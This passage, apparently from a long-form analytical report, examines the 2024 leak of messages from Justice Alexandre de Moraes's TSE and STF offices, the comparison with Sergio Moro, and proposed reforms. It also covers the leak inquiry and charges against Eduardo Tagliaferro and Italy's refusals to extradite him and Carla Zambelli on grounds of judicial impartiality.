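In Yamin's view, a judge may ask for a better report, but one who has already decided on a fine or a block and then has someone produce the evidence is no longer impartial, and the evidence could be void. He believed that Moraes had only asked for improvements. The November 2022 request about Constantino is a borderline case. Folha had Moraes's own words in a screenshot that Vieira forwarded. Moraes wanted Tagliaferro to analyse the posts to see whether they could block Constantino and set a fine, which left the outcome open. Vieira then told Tagliaferro that the STF would block and fine Constantino, and asked him to do a good job on the report. The instruction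 about X, which Folha published three weeks after Yamin spoke, looks more like what Yamin ruled out, since Moraes announced the removal order and the fines before the reports existed.

Most of the lawyers quoted in the press that week sided with Moraes or thought the evidence too thin. Of the six Valor Econômico interviewed, five (Serrano, Neisser, Machado and the criminal lawyers Pierpaolo Cruz Bottini and Fernando Fernandes) said the messages did not prove he had broken the law. Bottini thought they referred to Moraes only indirectly. The sixth, Vera Chemim, thought Moraes might have exceeded his powers by having Tagliaferro look for evidence against particular people, though she said the signs of this needed confirmation. All six spoke before Folha published the New York messages.

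Amparo found the conduct opaque and improper, but not illegal as long as Moraes could lawfully have ordered the reports himself. Boghossian was harsher, writing that Moraes had previously acted openly and let the court review his decisions, but in this case had secretly skipped some steps and simulated others.

Some defenders focused on who gained from the story. José Dirceu, once Lula's chief of staff, noted in a Folha article reprinted by TRF1 that the story had appeared just as the municipal election campaign was starting, and argued that a weakened TSE would suit Bolsonaro's supporters. Luiz Felipe Osório, a law professor interviewed for Brasil de Fato's *Accusations against Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes are part of political disputes* (2024), saw the dispute as more political than legal, a fight between two factions of the Brazilian bourgeoisie. Both may be right about the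 politics, but that doesn't affect whether the reports concealed who had asked for them.

### The comparison with Sergio Moro

Greenwald's byline on the first article invited comparison with an earlier leak he had reported. In June 2019 he and his colleagues at The Intercept Brasil began publishing messages between Sergio Moro, the judge in the main Car Wash cases, and Deltan Dallagnol, who led the prosecutors. Moro had suggested changing the order of the operation's phases, passed on an informal lead and criticised the prosecutors' work. The STF later ruled that he had been biased against Lula.

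Chemim thought the two situations were similar and said Moraes's case should also lead to annulment. In both, a judge helped shape a case through private messages while the defence saw only the result.

The other five lawyers in Valor Econômico's survey rejected the comparison. Serrano said that Moro was conducting criminal trials, in which the judge must treat prosecution and defence equally. Bottini said that the Car Wash messages were worse in content, because prosecutors discussed leaking material to turn the public against defendants and using data that required a court order. Amparo, under the headline "Moraes is not Moro", wrote that Moro had directed prosecutors, who were not his subordinates, while Moraes's staff gave orders within offices he headed.

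Amparo's distinction rules out the accusation that a judge secretly helped one side defeat the other, but it makes Moraes's position more worrying in another respect. Dallagnol was independent of Moro and could have refused him. Tagliaferro doubted that some of the requests were the TSE's business, but he and the judge sending them both worked for Moraes.

### Proposals to separate the roles

The remedy most often mentioned in August 2024 was to end the fake news inquiry. Eliane Cantanhêde, a political columnist whose article is in TRF1, reported that STF justices had admitted over lunch on 15 August that they were uneasy about the inquiry's length, which was then approaching 2,000 days. She called on Moraes to announce his conclusions. The inquiry was still open in September 2026, when a column in Correio da Manhã (2026) noted that Moraes had just brought a fellow justice, André Mendonça,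 into it.

Closing the inquiry would have left the double role in place, because Moraes was also running the digital militias inquiry and a later TSE president could also have inquiries. A simpler reform, in line with Figueiredo's standard, would require every report to state who requested it and when. A judge could still choose targets, but defendants would know when this had happened.

Amparo and Machado both traced the problem to the rules that let one justice hold both posts. Removing STF justices from the TSE would require a constitutional amendment. A narrower rule could require a justice who becomes president of the TSE to hand any related STF inquiries to another rapporteur. The STF could probably make that change in its internal rules. Under it, the TSE could still pass on what it found, but a rapporteur who wanted a report would have to ask a colleague for it.

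## The leak inquiry, the charges and the Italian refusal, 2024 to 2026

While lawyers debated whether one justice should hold two posts, Moraes ordered the Federal Police to find out who had leaked the messages. He also became rapporteur of the new investigation, Inquiry 4972, which meant he was supervising a criminal case about the publication of his own aides' conversations.

### The search for the leaker

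The police started with Tagliaferro's phone. The São Paulo civil police had held it for about six days after his arrest in May 2023. Azedo (2024), in *Agressão doméstica de ex-assessor constrange Moraes*, wrote that Tagliaferro's brother-in-law had handed it over. A news report on the same page of Correio Braziliense said that, according to the police record, officers had sealed the device. Moraes's allies nevertheless suspected the civil police of the leak. If the seal held, someone who had the phone before or afterwards must have copied the messages.

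Tagliaferro told the Federal Police on 22 August 2024 that he had played no part in the leak, and he refused to hand over the phone without a court order. The police asked for permission to search him and his home, and Paulo Gonet, the head of the PGR, backed the request that afternoon. Gonet's filing (Procuradoria-Geral da República, 2024) lists two suspected offences under the Penal Code: breach of professional secrecy (Article 154) and disclosure of official secrets by a public servant (Article 325).

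Gonet argued that the leak was selective and aimed to discredit ongoing STF investigations. He called it a strategy to incite anti-democratic acts and destabilise the country's institutions. He wrote that the police needed the search to learn more about who was responsible and how far the conduct went, and because Tagliaferro would not hand over the phone. Gonet also wanted the police to have access to any bank, tax, telephone and computer records they found.

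Gonet's argument is weak on motive, because he claimed to know what the leaker intended while still seeking a search to help identify the leaker. The only publication he cited was Folha's first article. He also did not discuss whether the messages showed anything improper, which matters because an official who exposes misconduct by superiors has a better defence than one who leaks to help a suspect.

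Moraes ordered the seizure after the interview. Itabira Online quotes him as saying it was needed to investigate a leak meant to "attribute and/or insinuate" unlawful acts by members of the STF. The main target of those claims was Moraes himself. Tagliaferro's lawyer, Eduardo Kuntz, called the order an abuse of authority and said that his client was only a witness and that police would not normally seize a witness's property.

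Article 252 of the Code of Criminal Procedure bars judges from acting in cases in which they have a direct interest. Under Article 256, however, a party cannot disqualify a judge by insulting them or deliberately creating a conflict. Without that rule, a defendant could choose a judge by threatening all the others. But the rule fits Inquiry 4972 poorly, because Moraes's interest came from what he and his aides had written in 2022 and 2023, before the leak, and another justice could have supervised the same police work.

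### The impeachment campaign

Bolsonaro's allies in Congress were meanwhile preparing a petition to impeach Moraes. The Senate tries STF justices, and removing one requires the votes of two-thirds of its members. Azedo judged that Moraes's opponents lacked the strength to remove him.

He also thought that a separate dispute had revived the idea. Flávio Dino had suspended payments for budget amendments, which members of Congress use to direct public money, because the amendments lacked transparency. The full court unanimously backed him. A committee in the Chamber of Deputies then brought back a bill to limit what a single justice can order alone. Members of Congress therefore had other reasons to be angry with the STF, so support for impeachment is a poor measure of what they thought of the messages.

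The campaign did not remove Moraes, who was still running the fake news inquiry in September 2026. By September 2025 his opponents were also pursuing a parliamentary inquiry into abuse of authority. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Flávio Bolsonaro told the Senate's public security committee that the request for the inquiry already had its signatures and that he wanted to support it with evidence from Tagliaferro.

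### The January 8 Files and Tagliaferro's testimony

In August 2025 the organisation Civilization Works published the *January 8 Files*, about what its subtitle calls a secret judicial task force for mass arrests. The Senate committee credited the report to the journalist Michael Shellenberger. As Flávio Bolsonaro described the main allegation to the committee, people arrested after the attack of 8 January 2023 had stayed in prison or gone free depending on what they had posted on social media.

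If true, this allegation is more serious than most of what Folha published in 2024, because it concerns people's liberty and not only their accounts. A posted video that someone filmed while breaking into Congress can be proper evidence, but a post that only expresses support for Bolsonaro is not evidence of what its author did that day. Testing the allegation would require comparing individual posts with the detention orders.

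The committee heard Tagliaferro by video from Italy on 2 September 2025, the day the STF began trying Jair Bolsonaro over the alleged coup plot. Vieira and Vargas again stayed away, citing personal reasons.

The Senate's own lawyers later summarised what Tagliaferro had alleged over about nine hours. According to the Senado Federal's *Parecer nº 655/2025* (2025), he made four main claims:

- Officials at the TSE and the STF ran a parallel task force and steered investigations through messaging apps and personal email.
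- In a case involving businessmen, staff produced documents after the police searches and backdated them.
- Staff used GestBio, the TSE's biometric database, to identify people at the 8 January protest, which has nothing to do with elections.
- The STF and the PGR coordinated unofficially in private conversations.

The first claim largely matches the messages Folha had published. The second would be the most damaging in court, because a judge cannot have relied on a report that did not yet exist. Moraes said his office had followed the normal procedure.

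The fourth claim, which Folha reported that week, is Tagliaferro's accusation that Gonet acted with Moraes outside the proper procedure to investigate Bolsonaro's supporters. Gonet had been an electoral prosecutor at the TSE in 2022 and was now prosecuting Tagliaferro. If the accusation is accurate, both the prosecutor and the rapporteur had a personal interest in the case.

Tagliaferro's testimony is difficult to assess. He apologised to the country on behalf of the disinformation unit and said he had pretended to share Moraes's aims in order to gain trust and gather evidence. He said that once he realised something serious was happening, he deliberately deleted nothing. This is consistent with his earlier denial that he leaked the messages. But in his exchange with Vieira about Revista Oeste, he sounds more like a willing subordinate than someone secretly gathering evidence. By the time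 he testified, he also had a strong motive to accuse Moraes, who he said had frozen his bank accounts, property and vehicles.

The documents could matter more than Tagliaferro's testimony, but the Senate's lawyers could not confirm that they were genuine. He said a private expert had certified them, but the lawyers knew of no official validation. The files mixed WhatsApp screenshots with police reports and papers from STF inquiries, some of them still secret, and it was often unclear how one item related to the next.

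The committee had wanted to give the material to lawyers for the 8 January defendants, but the Senate's lawyers advised leaving access to the courts. They cited Operation Spoofing, the case about the hacked Car Wash messages, in which judges had controlled access to illegally obtained material. They suggested telling the bar association and the Public Defender's Office that the secret files existed, without sending them. The advice was cautious, but it meant defendants would have to ask the judiciary for material that might discredit an STF justice.

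### Four charges

The PGR's indictment of Tagliaferro went well beyond the secrecy offences of August 2024. Feitosa (2026), in *Itália barra extradição de Tagliaferro por parcialidade no Brasil*, lists four charges:

- breach of official secrecy;
- coercion in the course of legal proceedings;
- obstruction of a criminal investigation involving a criminal organisation;
- attempted violent abolition of the democratic rule of law.

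Itabira Online listed only the first three in October 2025. The Italian judges ruled on the fourth, so it was part of the extradition case.

The secrecy charge makes sense if Tagliaferro gave the messages to the press, but the fourth charge is much harder to apply to a leak. Article 359-L of the Penal Code requires violence or a serious threat, and publishing messages is neither, so the PGR would have to connect Tagliaferro with some kind of violence or threat to prove the charge. Gonet's 2024 filing had already laid a basis for the charge by describing the leak as part of a criminal organisation's strategy against the country's institutions.

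Brazil had already asked Italy to extradite Tagliaferro, an Italian citizen, when he gave his Senate testimony. Italian police detained him on 1 October 2025 to notify him of the request and then released him. He had to give an address and could not leave Italy.

In Brasília, the STF's First Panel, on which Moraes sits, considered the charges the following month. Particle.news' *Italy Sets Nov. 17 Hearing on Brazil’s Extradition Request* dated the online session 7 to 14 November. The panel accepted the charges, which made Tagliaferro a defendant but did not decide his guilt. The STF then set a hearing for 17 March 2026. Feitosa's article, from late October 2026, mentions no verdict.

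### The decision in Catanzaro

The Court of Appeal in Catanzaro, in southern Italy, refused the extradition on 29 April 2026. It registered the judgment only on 22 October, and the decision became public four days later. The court also lifted the travel ban and ordered the return of Tagliaferro's passports and identity documents.

According to Feitosa's article in Gazeta do Povo, the Italian judges found that Moraes had helped to run the investigation, assess the evidence and impose restrictions on Tagliaferro, although the leaked material also affected Moraes directly. They concluded that this combination of roles created objective doubts about whether the trial would be impartial. Such doubts depend on how a judge's position looks from outside, so the court did not need to find that Moraes was actually prejudiced.

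The court added that replacing Moraes, or having other STF justices take part, would not by itself fix the problem. That makes sense, since a new judge would inherit an investigation Moraes had already shaped, including the evidence he had allowed the police to collect. It also means Brazil has no obvious remedy short of redoing much of the case.

The judges considered the charge of attacking the democratic rule of law to be political. They also relied on the extradition treaty between Italy and Brazil, because of the risk to Tagliaferro's right of defence. Bonin (2026), in *Justiça italiana nega extradição de Eduardo Tagliaferro ao Brasil*, reported that in the court's view he could not get a fair trial in Brazil. Jornal de Brasília's *Itália nega extradição de Eduardo Tagliaferro, ex-assessor de Alexandre de Moraes* (2026) describes a weaker finding, that a Brazilian trial might not guarantee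 minimum defence rights.

The ruling was about the fairness of the case against Tagliaferro. It did not acquit him, and it did not decide whether the TSE's reports of 2022 and 2023 were legal or whether Moraes had been entitled to order them. An Italian refusal also does not oblige the STF to drop the prosecution.

Italian law allows the state that requested the extradition to appeal to the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for such cases. Feitosa reports neither an appeal nor an official Brazilian response. Brazil did respond publicly to another Italian refusal, in the case of Carla Zambelli.

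### The Zambelli case and Fachin's reply

Zambelli was among the targets of Vieira's requests in 2022, but the Italian case arose from her conviction over a hacking scheme. The STF sentenced her to ten years in prison for recruiting a hacker, Walter Delgatti Neto, to plant false documents in the computer system of the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts. One of the documents was a warrant for Moraes's arrest that appeared to be signed by Moraes himself. Zambelli fled in 2025 and ended up in Italy, where she is also a citizen.

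A court in Rome authorised Carla Zambelli's extradition, but the Court of Cassation overturned the decision on 22 May 2026 and she went free. The judges published their reasons in June. Correio do Brasil's *Itália nega extradição de Carla Zambelli citando Moraes* (2026) quotes their objection that Moraes was both the victim of the crime and a judge at several stages, including the enforcement of the sentence. They concluded that he had violated the principle of judicial impartiality.

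Edson Fachin, who had become president of the STF, replied with an official note, reported in Correio Braziliense's *STF reage à ofensiva italiana contra Moraes* (2026). Fachin said that the proceedings had followed the Constitution and respected the right of defence. He said that the First Panel had accepted the charges unanimously, and that it had considered and rejected every claim that Moraes was biased. He added that evidence gathered later had confirmed the grounds for the orders Moraes had issued alone. Fachin also said that the STF showed "marked deference" to other countries' extradition requests, an implied complaint that Italy had not done the same.

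The unanimous vote only partly answers the Italian objection. Moraes did not convict Zambelli by himself, but he was a member of the panel that did, and the other justices were working from an investigation he had directed. The evidence against her may well have been strong, but she was entitled to an impartial judge even if she was guilty.

The conflict was plainer in Zambelli's case than in Tagliaferro's because the forged warrant named Moraes. Tagliaferro's alleged crime exposed Moraes to criticism but did not make him a victim as directly. But the STF had already tried Zambelli, while the judges in Catanzaro had to predict how Tagliaferro's trial would go.

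The judges in Catanzaro had already decided in Tagliaferro's favour when Correio Braziliense suggested in June that he could use the Zambelli ruling against his own extradition. Their decision came more than three weeks before the Court of Cassation ruled on Zambelli, so the higher court's reasoning could have influenced the text they registered in October, but not the outcome. The two courts reached similar conclusions about Moraes's roles within a month of each other.

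Zambelli still faces a second extradition request, over a sentence of just over five years for chasing a man through São Paulo with a gun the day before the 2022 run-off. On 1 July 2026 the Court of Cassation also annulled the authorisation for that extradition and sent the case back to the lower court, as O Popular's *Corte Suprema de Cassação da Itália anula decisão que autorizava extradição* reported. The new hearing was due on 24 November, but the court postponed it to 2 February 2027, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Julgamento sobre extradição de Zambelli é adiado para fevereiro* (2026).

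### Challenges in Brazil

The First Panel rejected bias claims in Zambelli's case, but they concerned the hacking trial, and Correio Braziliense does not connect them with the 2024 messages. The panel's decision to try Tagliaferro was about the leak. Neither decision settled whether the TSE's reports were valid evidence. Habeas corpus petition 260918, linked to Tagliaferro's prosecution, was pending at the STF in September 2025. The Senate's lawyers discussed sending Tagliaferro's documents to the justice in charge of the petition.

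Other defendants may be able to use the Italian reasoning. Gustavo Badaró, who teaches criminal procedure at the University of São Paulo, told Correio Braziliense that people abroad could cite it against Brazilian extradition requests, because other democracies recognise the same principle of impartiality. Marcelo Crespo, a criminal lawyer, agreed but said that each country decides for itself. Both thought that people convicted over 8 January or the coup plot could also use the argument in Brazil. Badaró noted that the plot had included a plan to kill Moraes, who then helped to judge the accused. Crespo cautioned that the STF panel had already approved Moraes's role.

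Bolsonaro's lawyers had opened their own challenge in May 2026, requesting a review of his conviction and questioning how Moraes had acted in the trial. Wálter Maierovitch, a retired São Paulo appeal judge, thought Moraes should have stepped aside from any case in which he was a victim or directly affected, to avoid leaving the decisions open to attack later.
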